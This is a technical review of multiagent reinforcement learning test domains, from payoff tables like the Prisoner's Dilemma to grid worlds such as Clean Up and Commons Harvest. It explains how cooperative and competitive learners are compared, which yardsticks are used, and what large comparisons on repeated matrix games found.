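# Multiagent test domains for comparing cooperative and competitive learners, and what they reveal about long-term outcomes

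## What is a multiagent test domain, and what can a learner's results in it mean?

A multiagent test domain is an environment in which two or more agents act and each agent's rewards depend on what all of them do. Its rules determine what each agent observes, which actions it can take and what rewards result from each combination of actions. The smallest domains are payoff tables with four cells; larger ones include grid worlds, video games and simulated societies. Researchers use these domains to compare learners, which are procedures that change an agent's behaviour in response to its rewards and observations. Most of this work belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents improve by trial and error in a shared environment.

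Some researchers compare learners in test domains to choose an algorithm for a team of robots. Others want to know whether self-interested agents that adapt to one another over a long time end up cooperating or fighting. The same score can be a good result for one purpose and irrelevant to the other, so it helps to be precise about what a domain is and what a score in it measures.

### From one-shot games to Markov games

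In a one-shot game, all agents simultaneously choose one action each and receive a payoff. In a repeated game, they play the same payoff table repeatedly, and each can react to earlier rounds. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In a repeated two-action game, a policy that depends only on the last round has five parameters: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Tit-for-tat is one such policy, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action.

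A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, adds a situation that changes as the agents act. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state after each joint action, one reward function $R_i$ per agent, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Agent $i$ tries to maximise

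$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the list of everyone's actions. This covers the simpler cases too. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, point out that a repeated game is a Markov game with only one payoff table, and that the standard setting of single-agent reinforcement learning is a Markov game with only one agent.

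The Coin Game is a small example. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents pick up every coin they can, each averages zero. Defection in this game is a pattern of movement over many steps rather than a single action.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. At $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward 25 steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. This horizon is separate from the length of training. An agent might play episodes of 100 rounds and train on many thousands of them. A claim about "long-term" behaviour can refer to either the agent's reward horizon or the length of its training.

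### Four small games and their equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. A Nash equilibrium can still allow a Pareto improvement, which is much of what makes these games interesting. The tables below list the row player's payoff first.

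**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The conventional letters for the four payoffs are T for temptation (5), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, raising each player's payoff from 1 to 3. A game with this conflict between individual gain and joint result is called a social dilemma. If the game is repeated endlessly and agents value later rounds enough, it has infinitely many equilibria, including permanent defection and mutual tit-for-tat.

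**Stag Hunt** (with h between 0 and 4)

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, h |
| **Hare** | h, 0 | h, h |

In the stag hunt, nobody gains by betraying a partner who hunts stag, but hunting stag is risky because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, and both are better off hunting stag. In a third equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability h/4. For many learning processes, this probability also separates the starting points that lead to stag from those that lead to hare.

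**Matching Pennies**

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The payoffs in each cell sum to zero, so no Pareto improvement is possible. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

**Chicken**

| | Swerve | Straight |
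|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with P and S exchanged, so being exploited (1) is better than mutual aggression (0). The game now has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves a third of the time. On average, they crash in four rounds out of nine and get 1.67 each per round, well below the 3 each would get if both swerved.

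In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) accept equilibrium as a standard for learners in two-player zero-sum games like Matching Pennies, but find it much less clear what optimal play means in other games. Even in zero-sum games, equilibrium is a defensive standard. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random, which cannot lose on average, but Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium players never win tournaments; the winners succeed by predicting their opponents' moves.

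### Why learning beside other learners is different

A lone learner faces a fixed problem. The same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of results, today and after a million steps, so a best policy exists and the learner can approach it. Put a second learner in the domain and this breaks. From agent 1's side, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

$$P_{\text{eff}}(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

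which contains the other agent's policy $\pi_2$. Whenever agent 2 learns, agent 1's world changes, though nobody has touched the rules. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

Matching Pennies is a simple example of this. If the mismatching player favours tails, the matcher learns to play tails, the mismatcher then learns to play heads, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) describes learning agents as coupled dynamical systems, which can come to rest, cycle or behave chaotically, and notes that convergence is guaranteed only under restrictive assumptions.

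An agent's own actions also train its partner. Shoham and colleagues give a neat example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player in both columns, but the row player can earn more by repeatedly playing Up. An attentive column player learns to answer repeated Down with Left, which earns the row player 2, and repeated Up with Right, which earns the row player 3. This happens because the actions a player takes while learning also teach the other player how to respond.

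No policy is best against every opponent. A patient agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might face either a partner that always cooperates or one that cooperates until it sees a single defection and then defects forever. The best opening is to defect against the first partner and to cooperate with the second, but the agent can't tell them apart until it has tried defecting, and by then the second partner will never cooperate again. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) conclude more generally in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* that there can be no global optimum. A learner's score therefore always depends on which partners it played with.

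### Three meanings of "cooperative" and "competitive"

Papers call learners cooperative or competitive on three different grounds, often without saying which.

Du and colleagues call a domain cooperative if all agents share one reward, competitive if the rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive if each agent has its own reward and their interests partly overlap. The online guide *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* uses similar labels and adds "collaborative" for tasks with aligned goals but separate rewards. The labels describe the rewards, so a cooperative domain can still involve fighting. The guide lists the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge as fully cooperative, though it consists entirely of combat, because all the learners are on one side and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy army.

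Another ground is the objective, meaning the quantity the learner maximises. This can differ from the payoff the domain assigns. Here is the row player's view of the Prisoner's Dilemma under three objectives:

| Row, column | Own payoff | Team payoff (sum) | Relative payoff (own minus other's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
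| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A learner that maximises the team payoff should always cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects, so there is no longer a dilemma. A learner that maximises relative payoff should always defect, and is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Experimenters deliberately vary what learners are rewarded for. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes how changing only the reward when the ball goes out turns Pong into several very different games. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides twenty mixed-motive domains in which the payoffs stay fixed while the user switches the learners' reward between private, integrated and cooperative modes.

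The remaining ground is behaviour: what the agents end up doing. It does not follow from the other two. The best-known demonstration comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, who ran two kinds of learner on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Both kinds maximise only their own return. The naive learner adjusts its policy parameters $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, treating the opponent's parameters $\theta_2$ as fixed. The opponent-aware learner, LOLA, instead raises

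$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

which is its return after the opponent's next learning step, of size $\eta$. It can thus take into account how its own policy steers that step. Pairs of naive learners finished at −1.98 per round, almost complete defection. Pairs of LOLA learners finished at −1.06, and in 81% of cases played something consistent with tit-for-tat. Neither kind had any regard for its partner's reward.

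LOLA makes the strong assumption that each agent has access to its opponent's exact parameters. When the agents had to estimate these from observed play in the Coin Game, the share of coins they took in their own colour fell from around 80% to around 60%. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary self-interested agents without this assumption on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a randomly generated fixed policy, without being told which. These agents converged to cooperation. When they trained only against another learner, or received information identifying the partner, they converged to mutual defection.

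Because the agents faced so many unknown partners, they learned to adapt within an episode. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, in which a partner pushes it into cooperating while keeping the larger share. When two agents that had learned to extort met, the pressure each put on the other moved both towards cooperation. The game and the objective were the same in every condition, so a selfish objective alone cannot explain why selfish learners defect.

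Learners can also do badly when they have no conflict of interest. In a dispersion game, for example, both agents score only by choosing different actions. Zawadzki and colleagues found pairs of agents stuck choosing the same action as each other and earning zero. These agents used fictitious play, a classic learning algorithm that best-responds to the partner's past action frequencies.

### Yardsticks

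Even once the domain, the objective and the partners are clear, somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. These are the main measures:

- **Own reward:** the agent's average payoff per round.
- **Total welfare:** the sum of all agents' payoffs.
- **Equality:** how evenly the payoffs fall. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, use the product of the payoffs, which they call fairness. In Chicken as set out above, welfare is 6 whether both swerve or only one does, while the product is 9 in one case and 5 in the other.
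- **Regret:** how much more the agent would have earned from the best single fixed action, assuming that the others had acted exactly as they did.
- **Convergence:** whether play settles down, and whether it settles at an equilibrium. These are separate questions.
- **Worst-case reward:** what the agent gets against the most damaging possible opponent.

Take two learners that have finished training on the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. One has settled on tit-for-tat, the other on permanent defection. Over 100 rounds, the per-round figures are:

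| Yardstick | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward with a copy of itself | 3 | 1 | Tit-for-tat |
| Own reward against the other | 0.99 | 1.04 | Always defect |
| Total welfare with a copy | 6 | 2 | Tit-for-tat |
| Gap between payoffs with a copy | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Product of payoffs with a copy | 9 | 1 | Tit-for-tat |
| Regret with a copy | 2 | 0 | Always defect |
| At the one-shot equilibrium with a copy? | No | Yes | Always defect |
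| Worst-case reward | 0.99 | 1 | Always defect |

The regret row looks perverse because regret is calculated with the partner's actions held fixed. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. If one player's hundred cooperations are held fixed, the other could have earned 5 a round by defecting, so it has a regret of 2. In reality, the first defection would have ended the partner's cooperation. Shoham and colleagues criticize the no-regret standard on these grounds, since it dictates always defecting in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Zawadzki and colleagues found a related pattern in the Traveler's Dilemma, whose only equilibrium is one of its worst outcomes. Higher regret went with higher reward for nearly all the learners they tested in that game.

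A learner's own reward is the most natural of these measures, but it too is fragile, because it depends on the choice of partners. If tit-for-tat and permanent defection each play a copy of themselves and the other policy, tit-for-tat averages about 2.0 and permanent defection about 1.0. Adding one unconditional cooperator to the pool of partners puts permanent defection slightly ahead, 2.35 to 2.33, though neither policy has changed.

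Actual learners show a similar reversal. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared five of them in repeated matrix games, and the one that reached Pareto-optimal outcomes most often reached a Nash equilibrium least often. They did not name a best learner, because the right measure depends on the task. They suggest fairness for a team of robots that should drain their batteries evenly, and equilibrium for a marketing agent whose rivals may try to deceive it, because an equilibrium guarantees a minimum average payoff.

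## Which kinds of domain are in use, and what is each built to test?

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single action that the designer has labelled. In larger domains, an agent has to learn what cooperation involves, such as where to stand, when to fire, or how many apples to leave on a tree. Designers usually choose the rules to emphasize one difficulty, for example coordinating without a view of the whole map, or contributing when an agent could leave the work to others.

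### Team tasks with a shared reward

If all agents receive the same reward, they have no conflict of interest, and the remaining problem is coordination. That can be hard even in a table. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, include the climbing game, in which both players receive the number in the cell:

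| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best cell in the payoff matrix pays 11. But early in training, when the partner still acts at random, the row player averages 3.7 from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it learns to play A. The column player learns to play C for the same reason. This combination pays 5. The column player can improve that to 6 by switching to B, and the row player can then improve it to 7 by also switching to B. They are then stuck at 7, because any change by one player alone makes both worse off.

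The larger team tasks add movement and limited sight. In the particle worlds, agents are dots that move around a plane with landmarks. In one task, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener which landmark to move to. Both lose reward in proportion to the listener's distance from that landmark, so they have to develop a shared code for the landmarks. In another task, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, so they have to settle which agent goes to which landmark.

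Level-Based Foraging places agents and food items on a grid and gives each of them a level. Agents can pick up an item only if their combined level is at least the item's level. Two level-1 agents that want a level-2 item must both stand next to it and load it at the same step, because an agent that tries alone gets nothing.

In the warehouse task, robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them to a workstation and put them back. An empty robot can drive underneath the shelves, but a loaded one has to use the corridors, and each robot sees only the 3 × 3 square around it. The only reward is 1 point per delivery. An untrained robot rarely completes the whole sequence by chance, so the task mainly tests whether a learner can make progress when rewards are rare. Each robot normally earns its own reward, which makes the task collaborative in the sense used in *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*,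 but Papoudakis and colleagues gave all robots the same reward.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), consists of 14 battle scenarios in the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. An agent sees to a distance of 9 but shoots only to a distance of 6, so it often has to move before it can fire. It can't distinguish a teammate out of sight range from a dead one. The learning algorithm may use the full state of the map during training, but in tests each agent has only its own observations.

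Many scenarios require a particular battle technique. In one, three long-range units called Stalkers face five Zealots, which win at close range. The Stalkers can win only by leading the Zealots around the map and killing them one at a time. In another, six Zealots face 24 small, fast Zerglings and have to block a narrow passage together.

SMAC counts as cooperative despite the fighting because only one side learns, and all the learners share one reward for damage, kills and victory. The enemy units follow a hand-written script, so their behaviour is part of the environment's transition function.

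Samvelyan and colleagues see a practical advantage in having every SMAC team face the same scripted enemy, because researchers don't have to choose opponents. But a team may win by exploiting patterns in the script, so its win rate is weak evidence of how it would do against an enemy that adapts.

The same method can turn other competitive games into team tasks. In the particle world Predator-Prey, three slow predators chase a faster prey. Papoudakis and colleagues first trained all four agents, then fixed the prey's policy and trained new predators against it, which made the task fully cooperative without changing the rules.

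Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. Hints are scarce, so good teams develop conventions that give them extra meaning. For example, a hint that a card is red might also mean "play it now". These conventions are partly arbitrary, so two teams that each play well may not understand each other.

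In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and a reward for each soup they serve. They have to fill a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it without getting in each other's way. In some kitchens a counter separates the cooks, and neither can make a soup alone. Researchers often use Overcooked to pair trained agents with people.

### Zero-sum games

OpenSpiel is an open-source library of games, many of them board and card games for two players with opposed interests. An equilibrium policy in such a game guarantees a minimum average payoff, so researchers can grade a policy without choosing opponents for it. They calculate its exploitability, which is how far its average payoff falls below that guaranteed minimum when the opponent plays the best response to it.

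In Matching Pennies, suppose the player who wants the coins to match plays heads 60% of the time. An opponent who always plays tails wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, so the matcher averages −0.2 per round. The equilibrium policy guarantees an average of 0, so the matcher's exploitability is 0.2.

In small versions of poker, a computer can find the best possible opponent against a given policy by working through every sequence of cards and bets. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat the policy, but if that opponent fails, a better one might still succeed.

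Exploitability is a much less useful measure when players can gain together, because an equilibrium can then be bad for everyone, as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Grid worlds with mixed motives

Defection in a grid world is usually a pattern of behaviour rather than a single action, as in the Coin Game. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore label whole policies as cooperative or defecting, for example by how often an agent attacks. They then play the policies against each other and enter the average returns in a two-by-two table with the usual payoffs T, R, P and S.

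The domain is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Greed means that exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and fear means that mutual defection yields a higher payoff than being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

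Leibo and colleagues introduced two such domains. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire at the other agent is to have the apples to oneself. The experimenter can change how quickly apples grow back and how long a removed agent stays out.

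In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. If the second wolf is close enough when the first catches the prey, both receive a group reward. The experimenter sets the size of that reward and how close the second wolf has to be. Cooperating in Gathering only requires leaving the other agent alone, while in Wolfpack the wolves have to learn to arrive together.

Commons Harvest is about using up a shared resource. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the episode ends. A lone agent has good reason to harvest carefully, because it bears the whole loss from overpicking. In a group, the agent that takes a patch's last apple keeps the point for it, while everyone shares the loss of future apples.

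Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, give exact growth rates for their version. The waiting times follow from the probabilities:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

Perolat and colleagues' episodes last 1,000 steps, so at these rates a patch with one apple left is unlikely to recover before the episode ends. Results from different versions of a domain are not always comparable. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used growth rates two to five times as high and a different weapon. Its agents can take 50 points from a rival and lose 1 point themselves, instead of removing the rival for 25 steps as in Perolat and colleagues' version.

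### An episode of Clean Up

Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues describe in the same paper, has five agents, an orchard and a polluted river some distance away. Apples are worth 1 point each and are the only source of positive reward. At each step, new waste has a 50% chance of appearing in the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam and can fine each other.

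The episode begins with the river just above that level. No apples grow, however long an agent waits in the orchard. If two agents start cleaning the river, apples appear, and the three agents in the orchard eat them.

The real yields depend on the map and on the agents' skill, but made-up numbers for the next 100 steps show the conflict:

| Agents cleaning | Apples grown | Reward per agent in the orchard | Reward per cleaner |
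|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A cleaner that leaves for the orchard raises its own reward from 0 to 5. The rewards of the three agents already there fall from 20 to 5 each, and the group's total falls from 60 to 20. The last cleaner has no selfish reason to stay either, since it earns nothing at the river and could pick some of the remaining apples. If it leaves too, waste accumulates at about 50 pieces per 100 steps until the orchard stops producing.

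The agents could avoid this by taking turns at the river. They could also fine those who never clean, but the agent that imposes a fine loses a point while everyone benefits, so each agent does better if another does the fining. Trial and error also gives agents little evidence that cleaning is worthwhile, because the apples that cleaning produces appear later and elsewhere, and other agents eat most of them.

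Hughes and colleagues call Clean Up a public goods dilemma, in which cooperating means giving up some reward to provide something that everyone uses. Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which cooperating means limiting how much one takes from a shared resource. An agent that stands still for the whole episode therefore counts as cooperating in Commons Harvest but as free riding in Clean Up.

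### SocialJax and the classical dilemmas

SocialJax contains nine mixed-motive domains, mostly adapted from Melting Pot, an earlier suite for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Agents see an 11 × 11 window of the grid. The main advantage of SocialJax is speed, because thousands of copies of a domain can run at once on a graphics processor. Guo and colleagues completed a billion steps of the Coin Game, which they call Coins, in under three hours. They estimate that the same run would take about 150 hours with one of Melting Pot's public training programs and 1,300 with another. This speed makes very long training runs practical for more researchers.

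Guo and colleagues match each domain to a classical dilemma. They also measured how cooperators and defectors fare in groups of different composition, and reported whether greed or fear gives agents a reason to defect. The table combines the two:

| Classical dilemma | Domain | Main rule | Measured motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Coins | Taking the partner's coin earns 1 and costs the partner 2 | Fear |
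| Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, which set their payoffs when they meet | Mainly greed |
| Chicken | Mushrooms | A red mushroom pays its eater 1; a blue one pays 3, split among everyone else | Fear |
| Stag Hunt | Coop Mining | Iron pays a lone miner 1; gold pays 8 to each of two to four miners who work together | Mainly greed |
| Stag Hunt | Gift Refinement | A token turns into three when an agent gives it away, up to twice | Fear |
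| Tragedy of the commons | Commons Harvest (three maps) | Apples grow back only near other apples | Fear |
| Tragedy of the commons | Clean Up | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | Greed |

The first and last columns often don't match. Coop Mining should resemble a Stag Hunt, which involves fear without greed, but it shows mainly greed. Mushrooms should resemble Chicken, but it shows fear. In Coins, an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates, so the game lacks the greed of a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

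How Guo and colleagues chose their policies helps explain this. They trained their cooperators on a shared reward and their defectors on individual rewards. In Coop Mining, the cooperators tend to neglect iron, leaving more for a defector. Other cooperators might have mined both ores. The measured dilemma therefore depends on the policies as well as the rules, and a domain's classical label mostly reflects what its designer intended.

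### Domains with equilibria that researchers can calculate

Perolat and colleagues note that the standard tools of game theory can't generate predictions for worlds as complex as theirs. Coopetition-Gym, Pant and Yu's suite of twenty domains, avoids this problem by leaving out space. At each step, an agent chooses one number as its level of cooperation, and formulas determine the payoffs.

The suite's central device is an interdependence matrix. Its entry $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that agent $i$ places on agent $j$'s payoff. If $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff, then in the suite's integrated mode the agent tries to maximise

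$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

The weights represent how much the players depend on each other, not kindness. One domain models a joint venture between Sony and Samsung to make LCD screens. Sony relied heavily on Samsung's factories, so its weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86, while Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64. Suppose one company can give up 5 so that the other gains 6. Sony would accept, since −5 + 0.86 × 6 = 0.16. Samsung would refuse, since −5 + 0.64 × 6 = −1.16.

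Changing these weights can turn one game into another. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let both players place weight $D$ on each other's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3 + 3D$ and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $5D$ and defecting is worth $1 + D$. This produces three cases:

- **D below 1/4:** defecting is always better, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.
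- **D between 1/4 and 2/3:** it is best to do the opposite of the other player, as in Chicken.
- **D above 2/3:** cooperating is always better, and the dilemma is gone.

With the Sony and Samsung weights, this table has a single equilibrium, in which Sony cooperates and Samsung defects. Sony, the more dependent company, gets a payoff of 0, and Samsung gets 5.

Coopetition-Gym has 20 domains in four groups of five. The first group isolates interdependence. The second adds trust, which falls faster than it rises. From a level of 0.5, a strong sign of cooperation raises trust to 0.55, and an equally strong sign of defection lowers it to 0.35. The third group concerns teamwork and loyalty. In the fourth, agents respond to what their partners did over the last five steps.

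Pant and Yu give formulas for symmetric equilibria in the interdependence and teamwork domains. For the other two groups, they compute equilibria numerically because trust and memory keep changing the best response. The suite includes seven reference policies based on such calculations, so a researcher can see how far a learner is from a known solution.

Four domains, including the LCD venture, represent real business relationships. Pant and Yu set the domains' parameters from historical records, then checked whether simulated behaviour resembled what had happened. They advise reading these cases as existence proofs rather than representative samples. The suite also leaves out a large part of the learning problem, because an agent that can set its cooperation level directly never has to discover how to cooperate.

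### Negotiation games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. The first to control 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit to take a defended province, and that support can come from another player. Players therefore negotiate in private before they write their orders, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

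Diplomacy tests whether a player can judge when to trust an ally and when to betray one. Only one of the seven players can win outright, but any two can gain together at the expense of the other five. With more than two players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum payoff, so researchers can't grade players by exploitability as they do in two-player poker.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

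SocialJax and Coopetition-Gym are the newest of these suites. SocialJax includes fast, public implementations of Coins, Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Its nine domains do not include Gathering or Wolfpack, whose creators had not released the code as of 2019, according to Samvelyan and colleagues.

Coopetition-Gym works with the programming interface of PettingZoo, a library that contains the particle worlds and many board, card and Atari games. Pant and Yu recommend SMAC and its successor SMACv2 as a cooperative complement to their own suite. Papoudakis and colleagues released Level-Based Foraging and the warehouse task as open-source software and said they planned to maintain both. Researchers also still use plain payoff tables, as Weis and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

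| Family | Rewards | What agents observe | Are equilibria known? | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff tables | Any structure | Usually the previous actions | Yes, for one-shot games | Movement, limited sight and delayed effects |
| Team tasks (particle worlds, foraging, warehouse, SMAC, Hanabi, Overcooked) | The same for every learner | Often only nearby objects; in Hanabi, everyone else's cards | Rarely; researchers compare team scores | Cooperation between agents whose interests conflict |
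| Two-player zero-sum games (many in OpenSpiel) | Opposed | The whole board, or only some of the cards | Computable in small games | Whether agents find mutual gains |
| Mixed-motive grid worlds (Coins, Gathering, Wolfpack, Commons Harvest, Clean Up) | Separate and partly conflicting | Usually a window around the agent | Generally not; researchers estimate payoffs from trained policies | Exact distance from equilibrium |
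| Coopetition-Gym | Separate, with adjustable weights on partners' payoffs | The agent's own weights, unless the researcher hides them, and the current state | Yes, by formula or numerically | Whether agents can discover how to cooperate |
| Negotiation games (Diplomacy) | Rivals compete for one victory | The board and the agent's own conversations | No | The effect of one factor in isolation |

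## What did the large comparisons on repeated matrix games find?

Payoff tables leave out movement and limited sight, but they take little computation to run. Researchers can let a dozen learners play each other on hundreds of tables, for 100,000 rounds at a time, and see whether any does well in general. Between 2007 and 2012, comparisons of this kind produced three different winners, and one produced no winner. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which tables the researchers used, which learners they entered, how they set up the learners, and which rounds they scored.

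### Where the tables come from

For *Run the GAMUT* (2004), Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues searched several hundred books and papers and collected 122 sets of games that somebody had found interesting, from Chicken to models of competing firms. They found procedures for generating 71 of these sets and wrote 35 programs, called generators, to cover them. This took more work than the obvious method of filling tables with random numbers.

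Filling payoff tables with numbers drawn independently from a continuous range would have had zero probability of producing a game from any of the sets, because the sets require exact relations between payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell must cancel. In GAMUT's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players face the same T, R, P and S, so the eight numbers in the table must form four matching pairs. A learner's results on random tables are therefore weak evidence about how it would do on the games people study.

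Nudelman and colleagues ran three learners on 13 kinds of two-by-two game, with 100 payoff tables of each kind, to show that the choice of games matters. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth. Minimax-Q plays as if facing the most damaging opponent. WoLF shifts gradually, at a varying speed, towards actions with higher payoffs. Each pairing played ten runs of 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 rounds of each run counted.

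No learner was best in every comparison. Minimax-Q usually did worse than WoLF but dominated it on the Traveler's Dilemma. Results also depended on the scoring method. Minimax-Q looked weak when the researchers counted how often each learner earned at least as much as its opponent, but much more competitive when they compared the payoffs themselves.

### A simple learner comes first

Zawadzki and colleagues used GAMUT for a much larger comparison, which they ran on a test program called MALT and wrote up in 2008. They entered eleven learners:

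| Type | Learners | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent model | Fictitious play | Best-responds to the opponent's past action frequencies |
| Stubborn | Determined | Picks the one-shot equilibrium it likes best and plays its part forever |
| Switching | AWESOME, meta | Change between behaviours like the two above, depending on the opponent |
| Gradient | GIGA-WoLF, GSA, RVσ(t) | Shift probability step by step towards better-paying actions |
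| Value estimates | Q-learning, minimax-Q and a variant of minimax-Q | Estimate what actions are worth from experience |
| Baseline | Random | Plays every action equally often |

The 600 tables came from 13 generators and gave each player two to ten actions. Every learner played every other learner in both seats, as well as a copy of itself, for a total of 11 × 11 × 600 = 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds. Zawadzki and colleagues rescaled all payoffs to between 0 and 1 and scored only the last 10,000 rounds, so payoffs lost early in learning did not count against a learner.

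Q-learning is an old method for a single agent in a fixed environment. In a repeated game, it keeps one number $Q(a)$ for each of its own actions. After playing action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it updates that number:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the estimates are 5 for action A and 6 for action B. If the learner plays A and receives 1, the bracketed term is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the estimate for A becomes (1 − 0.1) × 5 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 5.14.

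The learner usually plays the action with the highest estimate. It plays a random action in about 400 of the 100,000 rounds, nearly all of them early. The term with $\gamma$ adds the same bonus whichever action the learner has just played, so the learner in effect compares the average payoffs of its actions. This version has no model of its opponent and no memory of the previous round, so it cannot play tit-for-tat.

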